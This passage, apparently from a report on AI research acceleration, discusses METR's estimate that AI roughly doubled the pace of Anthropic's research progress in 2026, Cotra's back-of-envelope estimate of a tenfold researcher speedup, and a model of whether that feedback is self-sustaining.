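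The figure of 2 is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could often plausibly interpret it in more than one way.

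Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while a private version of its report put the speedup just below 2x and said it could plausibly be higher. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles overall progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

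If AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's figure:

1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty.
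2. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers need a growing amount of help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that they now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which is close to the guess, though such reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys. Cotra thinks the acceleration could feed on itself, and that simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

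But progress can become twice as fast without passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that growth in staff and chips doubles research effort once a year. With a return to research of 1, software efficiency also doubles once a year. Now suppose that AI begins to help, and each doubling of efficiency adds half a doubling of research effort, which is half of what the threshold requires. Efficiency can still double twice a year. At that pace, AI adds one doubling of effort a year and the staff and chips add another, which is just enough to sustain it. Progress stays twice as fast for as long as the staff and chips keep growing, and slows down if they stop.

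By the same calculation, Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent estimate, a little over half of their threshold, implies that software progress would eventually become about 2.3 times as fast. METR's finding therefore roughly matches what the Cunningham model predicts for feedback that is strong but not self-sustaining. It is evidence against the view that AI was not speeding up AI research at all.

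The same finding is compatible with stronger feedback that has only begun to take effect. In that case, progress at Anthropic would become three or four times as fast, and then faster still, even if its staff and compute grew no faster than before. If the feedback is below the threshold, progress should settle at a higher speed. With AI's help increasing so quickly in 2026, one year of data can't distinguish the two cases.
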